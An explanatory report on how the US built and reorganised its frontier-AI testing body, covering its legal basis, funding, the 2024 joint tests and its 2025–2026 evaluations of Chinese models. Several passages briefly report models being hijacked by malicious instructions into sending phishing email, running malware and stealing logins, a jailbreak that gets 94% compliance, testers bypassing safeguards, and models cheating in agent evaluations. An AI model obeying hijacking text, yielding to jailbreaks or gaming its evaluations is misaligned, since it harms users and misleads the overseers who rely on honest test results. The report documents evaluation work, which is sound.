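# A national AI safety and security process inside a US government department: design options and the history of such bodies

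## What is a national AI safety and security process, and what can a department do?

A national AI safety and security process is the standing arrangement through which a government finds out what the most capable AI models can do and acts on what it finds. In the United States, its most visible part is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small centre in the Commerce Department. The Biden administration set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025. Its staff test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, largely under agreements in which developers voluntarily give the government access. FedScoop reported that the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic cover tests both before and after public release.

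The official vocabulary changed again on 29 September 2026, when President Trump told departments to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in the White House executive order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). For now, the new term covers the same technologies, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'*. CAISI accordingly changed its name to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to NIST's page of that name.

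### Five jobs

People who want the government to "test AI" can mean different things. A national AI safety and security process may combine five jobs: measuring what models can do, writing standards, receiving incident reports, deciding on release, and warning the president of a threat. An office can do any one of these jobs without the others. An invented example helps distinguish these jobs. A company called Marlow plans to release a model, Marlow 5, on 1 March.

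Measuring starts in January, when Marlow gives government testers access. They put the model inside a closed copy of a company network and watch whether it can find a flaw, get in and take over the main server. Marlow 5 succeeds in eleven of forty runs, up from two for the previous model. This is an evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. The testers report what they find and don't have to judge whether eleven is too many. NIST describes CAISI's remit as including unclassified evaluations of this sort, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Some of them need no agreement with anyone. According to NIST, the centre evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, a Chinese model whose developer had published it for anyone to download.

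A result of eleven out of forty means little if another team would have got twenty. Someone has to write standards that set how long each run lasts, how much help the tester may give, whether the model's safeguards are on, and what counts as taking over a server. Marlow's own staff, a competitor and an outside auditor can then all produce comparable results.

In May, two months after release, an agent built on Marlow 5 (a program that lets the model act on computers by itself) leaves the system it was working on and breaks into a supplier's. Marlow notifies a government office. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, treats such a report as a formal, one-way notice from a company to an authority, due within a fixed time after the event. The slides distinguish it from information sharing, which is continuous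 and goes in all directions, and from incident response, which means containing and repairing the damage. They also caution against assuming that a duty to report can replace the capacity to respond. The office can make little use of Marlow's notice unless someone there can read a log file.

The release decision comes in February, when an official has the testers' finding and must decide whether the 1 March date stands. To do that, the official needs a threshold written down in advance, a legal power to refuse, a deadline, and a way for Marlow to appeal. Some Trump administration officials had likened their planned oversight to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. The order that followed, Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence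 Innovation and Security* (2026), gives no power to refuse a release. It states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement.

Suppose, finally, that the testers find Marlow 5 gives usable help with one step in making a nerve agent, and that intelligence analysts expect a hostile state to have an equally good model by the autumn. These findings don't belong in a published test report. Somebody has to take them to the president, which requires security clearances and access to the White House more than power over companies. The Energy Department was given a similar duty in October 2024, when a memorandum from President Biden required it to send the president a yearly report on the radiological and nuclear risks of AI, according to AIP, the American Institute of Physics.

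Agencies in other fields often combine jobs such as testing and setting standards. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, draws a comparison with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which crash-tests cars, publishes the data and then sets national safety standards. But each added job needs its own legal basis, and measurement needs less legal authority than the others.

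### Who can create such a body, and who can end it

The least formal basis for such a process is a cabinet secretary's decision to arrange offices inside a department, using the staff, money and legal functions the department already has. The AI Safety Institute began that way. Biden's executive order on AI prompted its creation, but the order's instructions to NIST, printed in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), call for guidelines, best practices and testing environments, and do not mention an institute. Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* nevertheless describes the institute as established under the order.

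Trump revoked the order in January 2025, in his first week back in office, but the institute stayed open. That June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, gave it a new name and mission by announcement. If a secretary sets up a body, that secretary or a successor can redirect or close it without asking Congress.

An executive order is an instruction from the president to officials. It can set several departments to work on one deadline, which no single secretary can do. To put a duty on a private company, however, the president has to use a power that Congress has already granted. Biden's Executive Order 14110 used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law about industrial readiness for national defence. It told the Commerce Department to require developers to report on their training plans, the security of their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the results of their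 safety tests. Until the department set its own threshold, the requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and to some biological models at a lower level. Trump's June 2026 order invokes no comparable power over developers, and the framework it offers them is voluntary.

A later president can revoke an executive order with a signature. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, now marks Biden's order as defunct in its entry *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*.

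A statute is harder to remove, because repealing one takes both houses of Congress and the president's signature, or two thirds of each house if the president vetoes the repeal. CAISI has no statute behind it. A bipartisan draft bill of June 2026 would codify the centre, which means establishing it in statute, as FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports. The Republican congressman Jay Obernolte, one of the bill's two lead authors, had already argued for this at a House hearing, where he called it unhealthy for each administration to "spin up a brand-new agency", according to MeriTalk. Even with a statute in place, a president can leave the director's post empty, and a secretary can give the office very little to do.

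Congress handles funding in two steps. An authorisation is a law that permits a programme and often names a sum for it. An appropriation is a law, normally an annual one from a different committee, that provides the funds. The Constitution lets no money leave the Treasury without an appropriation, and the Antideficiency Act forbids officials to spend or promise more than they have received. FedScoop reported that the June 2026 draft would authorise $100 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2029. If Congress passed that bill and appropriated nothing, CAISI would have a permanent legal mandate but no money to pay testers or rent computers. Congress did something similar to its own Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, when it ended the office's funding without repealing its founding statute.

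CAISI, by contrast, has money, about $10 million a year according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, but no authorising law of its own. It can work for as long as the people above it want it to. Executive orders also depend on continued support. Executive Order 14409, for example, takes effect "subject to the availability of appropriations".

### Bureaus and independent agencies

The centre is not independent in the legal sense, although that same Associated Press story calls it "an independent division of the Commerce Department". CAISI sits inside NIST, which is a bureau, meaning a component of a cabinet department. The head of NIST, who is also the centre's acting director, answers to the Commerce Secretary. The secretary answers to the president, who can dismiss a secretary at any time for any reason.

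An independent agency stands outside the cabinet departments. Many are led by commissioners who serve fixed terms, and Congress has often provided that a president may remove them only for cause, such as neglect of duty. Because of this independence, Biden's 2023 order on AI, Executive Order 14110, used softer language for independent regulators than for departments. It excluded them from its definition of "agency", and while it said that secretaries "shall" assess the risks of AI in critical infrastructure, it said that independent regulators "are encouraged, as they deem appropriate", to contribute. The distinction between independent agencies and departments is less firm than it was in 2023, because Trump has since claimed authority to supervise such commissions and has dismissed some of their members.

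A body's place in government does not determine its powers. The Food and Drug Administration is part of a cabinet department and decides which medicines companies may sell. The National Transportation Safety Board is an independent agency that can investigate a plane crash and recommend changes but cannot order an airline to make them.

### Standards, rules and licences

A standard is an agreed way of doing or measuring something. If a standard for cyber tests prescribes forty runs of ten hours each, Marlow can follow it, adapt it or ignore it. Adapting or ignoring it is not in itself an offence, though customers and insurers may care, and a court may later ask Marlow to explain its choice.

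A rule is binding. An agency can make one only where Congress has authorized it to, and for most rules that bind companies it must first publish a proposal, take public comments and respond to the main ones. Companies can then challenge the final rule in court. A rule might require every developer above a certain size to carry out the forty runs and file the results. Marlow would break the law if it didn't file. It could still release the model on 1 March, however bad the results were, unless the rule also set a limit.

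Under a licensing requirement, Marlow may not release the model until an agency has reviewed that particular model and given permission, so a delay by the agency is enough to stop the release. Executive Order 14409 declines to authorise this arrangement, and most of the dispute over an "FDA for AI" is about it.

Voluntary standards sometimes become mandatory. Biden's order directed officials to incorporate NIST's voluntary framework for managing AI risk into safety guidelines for critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems, and then to take steps to make all or part of those guidelines mandatory. A company that helps write a voluntary standard therefore has reason to wonder whether it will later become a requirement.

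### NIST, and why the work began there

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is the federal government's measurement laboratory. Congress founded it in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards and gave it its present name in 1988. It maintains the country's official units of measurement, runs atomic clocks, sells reference materials that other laboratories use to check their instruments, and publishes widely used guidance on computer security. Some of its security standards bind federal agencies. It does not regulate private industry, so it cannot fine a software company or order a product off the market. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a topic page last revised in September 2026, lists the agency's AI work as research, testing and evaluation, guidelines and standards, and help with putting good practice to use.

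NIST was well suited to a government that wanted to test frontier models in 2023. The first principle in Biden's order was that AI must be safe and secure, and the order called for reliable, repeatable and standardised evaluations. Designing these is a measurement problem, and NIST had already published its risk framework for AI. It also had its own statute, budget and staff, so the government did not have to wait for Congress. Developers risk less by showing an unreleased model to people who cannot punish them for what they find. But a laboratory without regulatory powers sees only what companies choose to show it, and if it finds something alarming, it can only publish, advise or tell someone more powerful.

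Both parties have found uses for NIST, but somewhat different ones. At Obernolte's hearing, MeriTalk reported, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, supported writing CAISI into law but wanted it to concentrate on standards, which he said NIST is "really good at". In June 2026, Executive Order 14409 put the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency in charge of the administration's work on the cyber capabilities of frontier models. They must consult the Commerce Department, acting through NIST, among others.

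### Chronology, 2023 to 2026

- 30 October 2023: President Biden signs Executive Order 14110 on AI.
- November 2023: The Commerce Department sets up the AI Safety Institute at NIST.
- 24 October 2024: Biden signs the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*.
- 20 January 2025: President Trump revokes Executive Order 14110.
- 3 June 2025: Commerce Secretary Lutnick renames the institute CAISI.
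- 2 June 2026: Trump signs Executive Order 14409, which calls for a voluntary framework for access to frontier models.
- 29 September 2026: Leading AI companies sign a voluntary accord with Trump on internal controls and outside audits.
- 4 October 2026: Trump announces the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force on AI under the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton.
- 3 November 2026: Democrats win majorities in both houses of Congress, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.
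- Early December 2026: Officials meet the accord's signatories, who promise to hire outside auditors by the end of the year, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026).

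## What did the US AI Safety Institute do between 2023 and January 2025?

Congress gave NIST work on AI almost three years before the AI Safety Institute existed and nearly two years before ChatGPT appeared. According to the notes in the U.S. Code, the National AI Initiative Act of 2020 became law on 1 January 2021 as part of a larger defence act and added a section to the statutes that govern NIST. Under that section, NIST supports AI standards and had to write a voluntary framework for managing AI risks, but the section does not create a testing institute.

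Most of the instructions on testing came from President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. According to the Federal Register text, Biden gave NIST 270 days to extend its risk framework and secure software guidance to generative AI. By the same deadline, NIST had to start work on benchmarks for dangerous capabilities, particularly in cybersecurity and biosecurity, and write procedures for red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave.

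The Energy Department also had 270 days to plan its own evaluation tools and test facilities. The tools had to show whether a model's output could pose a nuclear, biological or chemical threat, or endanger energy supplies or other critical infrastructure. Homeland Security had more of a coordinating role. Agencies that regulate critical infrastructure had to send it yearly assessments of AI risks in their sectors, and it had to set up a board of outside experts. None of these tasks made one office responsible for dealing with developers for the whole government.

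### Setting up the institute

NIST announced the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to support the duties the order gave Commerce, MeriTalk reported. Commerce chose the institute's leaders in February 2024. The director was Elizabeth Kelly, who had been an economic adviser in Biden's White House. In April, Commerce added Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, as head of AI safety. The institute released a strategy in May. It planned to test advanced models, write guidelines on evaluation and on reducing risks, and carry out and coordinate technical research, according to MeriTalk.

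For fiscal year 2024, Congress let NIST spend up to $10 million on the institute. That wasn't enough to employ its own specialists in hacking, virology and nuclear weapons, and the institute borrowed people from other agencies for its tests. NIST also assembled a consortium of companies, universities and other groups to help with guidelines. In November 2024 the institute published one of its early products, voluntary guidance on AI-generated content such as child sexual abuse material, impersonation and fraud. This guidance had little to do with frontier models.

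### The agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic

The US institute needed a developer's consent to test a model before its release. The UK institute obtained such consent before the US institute did. Anthropic gave the UK institute an early version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before the model's launch in June 2024, and the UK institute shared its results with the US institute under a partnership the two had signed in April.

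On 29 August 2024 the US institute announced separate memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes access to "major new models" before and after their public release, and joint research on how to evaluate and reduce risks. The institute also planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the companies.

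When testers get access to a model before release, the developer can still fix what they find, but time is short and the model may not be finished. After release, testers can take longer and study the version that people are using.

The memoranda were not legally binding (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*), so either company could have released a model over the institute's objections without breaking any law. NIST's announcement does not define a "major" model, and it mentions no minimum testing period, no result that would count as unacceptable and no promise to delay a launch.

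Even so, the agreements went further than the safety commitments that 16 companies had made to the Biden administration, because they let government staff examine the models, as FedScoop noted. The companies also had a reason to cooperate. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic Agree to Work With US Institute on Safety* (2024) reports that they signed during a growing push for binding rules, including a disputed bill in California.

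### The joint tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

The institute used its new access twice that autumn, each time testing a model alongside the UK institute. The models were an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 22 October 2024, and OpenAI's o1, released on 5 December. Both tests covered biology, cyber attacks, and software and AI development. The Claude test also covered safeguards, which both institutes could usually get around, as earlier research on other models had suggested.

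The US and UK AI Safety Institutes described their testing procedure in a technical report on Claude (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). Staff first ran the tests on a practice set of tasks and read the logs by hand to find faults in their set-up. They corrected the prompts and tools, ran the full set and reviewed the results. They then compared the new model with similar publicly available models.

For the cyber and software tasks, the testers ran the model as an agent. Their program sent the model a task description and a list of tools, turned the reply into a command, ran that command in a closed virtual environment and sent back the output. This repeated until the model finished or ran out of steps. In a typical cyber task, the model had to find a "flag", usually a random string of characters hidden on a target system, which allowed automatic scoring. Each model had ten tries at a task and passed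 if it succeeded once.

The UK institute graded its 47 cyber tasks by the skill a person would need. A "technical non-expert" might be a software engineer with little knowledge of security, and a "cybersecurity apprentice" has one to three years of professional experience. On some tasks that Claude had failed, the institute's staff gave it hints or stepped in when it got stuck, to find out how much human help it needed to succeed.

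The table compares the main scores of models from late 2024 with those of the best older model in each test.

| Test | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best comparison | o1 | Best comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: 40 public cyber challenges | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| UK: cyber tasks, non-expert level | 90% | 82% | 79% | 90% |
| UK: cyber tasks, apprentice level | 36% | 29% | 46% | 46% |
| US: improving a machine-learning model (100% = best human result) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
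| UK: software engineering | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| UK: general reasoning | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

Many of these gaps are tiny when counted in tasks. Claude solved 13 of the 40 American challenges, against 14 for the best older model. The UK institute's test of Claude had only 14 apprentice-level tasks, so 36% against 29% means five tasks against four. The published figures also disagree on o1's apprentice score, which is 36% in NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* and 46% in the technical report.

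The clearest advance was on the American cyber challenges, where o1 solved 18, including every one that any comparison model had solved and three cryptography problems that none of them had solved.

In biology, only the US institute published results. It used multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research, such as how to correct a failed protocol or work with a DNA sequence. PhD-level experts had already answered these questions to provide a human baseline. Claude scored well below the experts on cloning, protocols and scientific figures, and did about as well as them on data tables. When the testers gave it a programming tool with biological software, it did slightly better than the experts on DNA and protein sequences. The testers left weapons knowledge out of the questions. They wanted future studies to measure whether AI helps people carry out real laboratory work, which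 multiple-choice scores can't show.

Both technical reports warn against taking the results as a sign that a model is safe or appropriate for release. They list among their limits that the testers had only a short period of access and spent far less on each task than a human expert would have cost, so the scores may understate what a determined user with more time and money could get out of the models. The testers had also tuned their agent software mainly to the Claude models, which could favour Claude in comparisons.

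The institutes tested an early version of o1 that did not have all the safeguards planned for release (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). This version made errors when it called tools or formatted its output. Staff adapted their software to help it recover, but cautioned that a version better suited to tools might score higher on many tests. The weak result in software engineering is therefore poor evidence of the released model's ability.

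The institutes gave each company their findings before release. NIST published its summaries 28 days after the launch of Claude and 13 days after the launch of o1. The summaries show that the government could test an unreleased model on a company's schedule. Neither mentions a change that a developer made in response, so they don't establish whether testing made either product safer.

### Dividing the work across the government

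On 24 October 2024, Biden issued the *National Security Memorandum on AI* (Executive Office of the President, 2024), which made the institute the government's main point of contact with AI developers for voluntary testing of models before and after release. If any agency concluded that a model could seriously harm public safety, the institute would pass the finding and any advice to the developer. Agencies that tested models had to share their results with the institute within 30 days, subject to the rules on classified information.

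Biden divided the testing itself by secrecy and subject:

- Commerce, through the institute, led unclassified tests of cyber, biological and chemical risks, and of models' ability to act on their own.
- The National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency within the Defense Department, had to develop classified tests of how far a model could speed up cyber attacks.
- Energy led on nuclear and radiological risks, using both classified and unclassified tests. It also had to set up a pilot project with facilities for classified chemical and biological tests.
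- Homeland Security supplied expertise and threat information on chemical and biological weapons, and helped interpret results.

The rest of the Defense Department had a smaller role, mainly advising on plans for the classified chemical and biological tests. Each agency could still test models it was considering buying. The institute was not responsible for judging whether a model suited the government's own national security work.

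Developers would so have one office to contact, while classified knowledge stayed with the agencies that held it. But the institute could lead only the unclassified work and had to rely on others for some of the most sensitive questions. Its own testing was also "subject to private sector cooperation".

The memorandum called on the institute to seek tests of at least two frontier models and to issue guidance for developers within 180 days, by April 2025. A report to the president was due within 270 days, by July 2025, and every year after that. Even the earliest testing deadlines, which gave the NSA and the Department of Energy 120 days to build their new capabilities, fell on 21 February 2025, a month after Biden left office.

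The institute began to put the arrangement into practice on 20 November 2024, when it set up and chaired the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce. The Department of Energy's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* (2024) lists the members. The Department of Energy took part through ten national laboratories, including Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, which work on nuclear weapons. The Department of Defense took part through the NSA and its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, and the Department of Homeland Security through its cybersecurity agency, CISA. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency, contributed biological expertise.

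The members were to develop new tests, assess national security risks together and run joint red-teaming exercises. Each would contribute its own experts, equipment and resources, and the announcement mentions no separate budget. Agencies had already worked together in some of these ways on the o1 test. Specialists from the NSA and CISA read transcripts of the model's attempts and judged how realistic the tasks were, while experts from the NIH and Homeland Security helped with biology.

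The launch coincided with the first meeting, in San Francisco, of an international network of similar institutes. The American, British and Singaporean institutes had run a pilot test on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B for the network. Their purpose, according to NIST, was to learn how to run a test jointly. They acknowledged that some of their benchmarks were probably too easy to distinguish good models from better ones.

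### The compulsory route

Meanwhile, the Bureau of Industry and Security, another part of Commerce, best known for controlling exports, was responsible for carrying out the reporting requirement in Biden's order. On 26 January 2024 it sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as building, or planning to build, powerful models. On 11 September it proposed a rule to make such reporting routine (Federal Register, 2024).

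The rule would have kept the order's general threshold for models. It would also have covered very large computing clusters (at least 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second, with links of 300 gigabits a second or faster), according to the law firm Akin Gump's summary, *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*. Every quarter, a company would have told the bureau what it had done and what it planned for the next six months. The bureau would then have sent further questions.

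Those questions would have covered the security and testing matters the order listed. On red-teaming, the bureau wanted to know about tests of whether a model could help with biological weapons, discover software flaws or copy itself. It promised to keep the answers confidential. A company that dropped below the thresholds would still have had to file seven quarterly reports confirming that nothing had changed.

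Like the order's reporting requirement, the rule was based on the Defense Production Act, so the bureau had to explain how commercial AI models related to defence supply. It argued that makers of aircraft, missile launchers, surveillance equipment and security software already used AI and would need the strongest models to stay competitive. The government couldn't rely on those models without knowing how developers had tested and protected them.

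The argument was more strained for tests about biological weapons. The bureau reasoned that the government had to know whether the defence industry needed investment to counter such dangers. The order also covered matters well beyond defence. In a paper on Biden's use of this "Cold War–era law", the Mercatus Center, a research centre that generally favours free markets, pointed to the order's concern with discrimination and job losses.

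The voluntary agreements let government testers examine a model themselves, but only while the company was willing. The rule would have required companies to disclose their own test results, but not to hand over the model or wait for permission to release it. With both, the government could have compared a company's reported results with its own measurements.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's proposed rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), was open for comment until 11 October 2024. The Commerce Department had not issued a final rule when President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, and a tracker of federal rules still listed it as a proposal in February 2026. The revocation removed the instruction behind the rule, but not the department's power to collect information. That power comes from the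 Defense Production Act, and an older executive order had delegated it to Commerce.

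## What became of the institute after the change of administration in 2025?

The 2024 Republican platform called Biden's AI order "dangerous" and promised to repeal it, according to The National's *US government AI oversight body removes word 'safety' from its name* (2026). Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, which required officials to review agencies' actions under the old order and write an AI action plan within 180 days.

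Revoking the order did little direct damage to the AI Safety Institute. NIST's main tasks under it had been due in July 2024, and the institute did not legally depend on the order. The next Commerce Secretary would decide the institute's future, and the administration took more than four months to announce a plan.

Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, left in February 2025, but at least one of its senior technical people stayed. NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*, from spring 2024, lists a leadership team of seven, including Paul Christiano. He was still head of AI safety in July 2026, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

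### A new name and new tasks

Howard Lutnick, Trump's Commerce Secretary, announced the change on 3 June 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* describes the new centre as "pro-innovation" and "pro-science", and links AI to economic and national security. ASME, an engineering society, reports in *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security* that Lutnick also said people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators.

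The complaint doesn't describe the institute very well, since the institute had no power to regulate anyone. The closest Biden's programme came to regulating frontier models was the unfinished reporting rule, from a different part of Commerce.

The table compares the institute's work with the task list that CAISI received in June 2025.

| Subject | AI Safety Institute | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | Identify and reduce AI safety risks; promote trustworthy AI | Help to harness and secure the potential of commercial AI |
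| Testing | Voluntary agreements; unclassified tests of cyber, biological and chemical risks, and of models' ability to act on their own | Voluntary agreements; unclassified tests of "demonstrable risks, such as" cyber, biological and chemical ones |
| Guidelines | Evaluation and risk reduction, including the misuse of AI-generated content | Measuring and improving security; helping industry to write voluntary standards |
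| Other agencies | Chairs the TRAINS Taskforce | Develops and runs evaluations with defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence bodies |
| Foreign models | No separate task | Compare American and "adversary" models; track the use of foreign ones; look for backdoors and covert influence |
| Work abroad | Joint tests with similar institutes | Oppose "burdensome" foreign rules; secure American dominance of international standards |

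The old aim of reducing safety risks, which ANSI (2024) gave when it reported the first appointments, disappeared. The ability of models to act on their own is also no longer a named subject. CAISI can still test for it, because the words "such as" introduce the named subjects, and the centre's research blog has covered models that cheat in evaluations of AI agents. Biological, chemical and cyber testing remained, along with the voluntary agreements that made it possible.

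In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, Chris MacKenzie of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation described the change as a continuation of the institute's "core mission under a new name" and credited support from both parties.

But the additions gave the office a different kind of task. The institute had assessed whether models were dangerous, while CAISI must also determine whether American models are ahead of Chinese ones. CAISI must promote American interests in standards and regulation abroad as well, so the same staff compare the two countries' models while working for an office that is officially on the American side.

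The AI Action Plan of July 2025 strengthened that part of the job. Under the plan, CAISI was to research and publish evaluations of Chinese frontier models, looking in particular for censorship and Communist Party talking points. It was also to work with developers to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, so its work was not limited to foreign competitors.

In May 2026, NIST dropped "safety" from the name of the consortium of companies and universities it had assembled around the institute, citing a recommendation in the plan. The consortium had grown from about 200 members to about 280 by then. It now has six task groups, including one on chemical and biological security and another on risks and impacts, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. FedScoop found no public record of the consortium's meetings or accomplishments,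 so it is hard to judge what it had achieved by that point.

CAISI's second change of name, to CAISSI, had more to do with the September 2026 order on vocabulary than with its mission. According to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), that order changes no statute. The tasks listed on the centre's own page in November 2026 closely match those that SSTI, an innovation policy non-profit, had printed in 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI".

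### The tests of Chinese models

In the autumn of 2025, CAISI published an evaluation comparing three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). The tests covered 19 benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a method of scoring). Some were public, and others were private benchmarks that CAISI had built with universities and federal agencies.

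NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* gives these main results:

- The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model, V3.1, on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the American model solved over 20% more.
- One American model performed about as well as V3.1 across the 13 performance benchmarks and cost 35% less on average.
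- Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were 12 times as likely as agents built on American frontier models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.
- When testers used a common jailbreak, a way of phrasing a request to get around a model's safeguards, R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests. The American models complied with 8%.
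- DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many false or misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

Lutnick concluded that American AI "dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". The security results support much of this. Anyone who wanted an AI agent to read email or handle passwords had reason to avoid these DeepSeek models. The performance gap, about 20% in the areas where DeepSeek did worst, is weaker support for his claim that DeepSeek was "trailing far behind".

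The method has several weaknesses. Outsiders can't repeat tests on private benchmarks, although keeping the questions private stops developers from training models on the answers. The cost comparison uses only one American model, so it doesn't show that American models are generally cheaper. For hijacking and propaganda, NIST's announcement gives only ratios, and "12 times as likely" could mean 12% against 1% or 60% against 5%. The propaganda test is a fair test of Chinese influence, but it measures political bias in general poorly because it covers only one government's narratives.

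Jailbreak scores are particularly hard to interpret for models that anyone can download, because someone who runs such a model on their own computers can remove or bypass its safeguards without cleverly worded prompts. NIST (2026) acknowledged this limit in its summary of a later test, which covered GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai.

CAISI uses more measured language about that test. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026 as an open-weight model, which users can download. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) concludes that it was "probably" the most capable open-weight model at its release. Its overall ability was similar to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from about six months earlier (December 2025), and its cyber ability to that of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, from about four months earlier (February 2026). It did better than other Chinese open-weight models against hijacking and jailbreaks,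 though CAISI called it only "potentially more robust".

CAISI rated models' overall ability on a scale where each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. If one model has a 50% chance of solving a task, a model rated 400 points higher has about a 91% chance, or odds of ten to one. The scale can be used to compare models over time, and the published chart shows the uncertainty around each estimate. The estimates depend on which tasks CAISI chose.

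On 23 July 2026, CAISI and the UK institute published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. According to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the tests included ExploitBench, in which a model must build a complete, working attack from a known software flaw. The 2024 partnership had therefore survived both the change of administration and the new emphasis on competition.

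NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* includes the complaint that CAISI has revealed little about how it evaluates models. This is overstated for GLM-5.2, since CAISI's 21-page assessment has appendices on the tests and calculations. The complaint is fairer for unreleased American models, because CAISI has kept most of its tests of them out of public view.

### April to July 2026

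In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became director of CAISI, but the White House removed him after four days. The reported explanation comes from unnamed sources. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the White House had realised Burns used to work for Anthropic, with which the administration was in dispute. Some officials gave a similar explanation to the Wall Street Journal, in a story that the Hindustan Times republished as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

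Chris Fall replaced him within days. Fall had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term and then worked for MITRE, a non-profit research organisation. A NIST spokesperson confirmed the appointment to MeriTalk.

On 5 May, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. They allow tests before and after release and support testing in classified settings. Developers often give the centre versions of their models with fewer safeguards, or none, so that testers can see what the models can do. Specialists from other agencies can join the testing through the TRAINS Taskforce.

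By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations under its agreements with developers, including evaluations of models not yet released, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. CAISI had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit Lutnick's instructions and the Action Plan. Neither this announcement nor the 2024 announcement of the first agreements mentions a minimum testing period or a result that would stop a release.

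Later that month the announcement disappeared from the Commerce Department's website. Transformer reported that the department gave no explanation. People familiar with the matter told the Wall Street Journal that White House officials had ordered the removal while they finished an executive order on frontier models. Unnamed sources told both outlets that the testing was continuing despite the removal.

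Trump signed the order, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June. The following week the Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while the government put the order into effect. The Journal named one of those officials, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, but did not name its sources. Some in the administration saw the instruction as an attempt by Cairncross and his allies to gain control of testing. Others were annoyed because they thought the executive order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

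White House spokeswoman Liz Huston told the Journal that many agencies were contributing to Trump's AI agenda and that Cairncross was doing "excellent work". In her quoted reply, she neither confirmed nor denied the halt.

Yet the GLM-5.2 assessment appeared on 17 July and the Kimi K3 assessment six days later. Either officials had lifted the halt by then, or they had made an exception for Chinese models. An exception would make some sense, because CAISI can download and test an open-weight model without the developer's cooperation or confidential information. The two assessments did not restore the regular release of findings about the leading American models, which the Journal had thought was at risk. Members of Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped.

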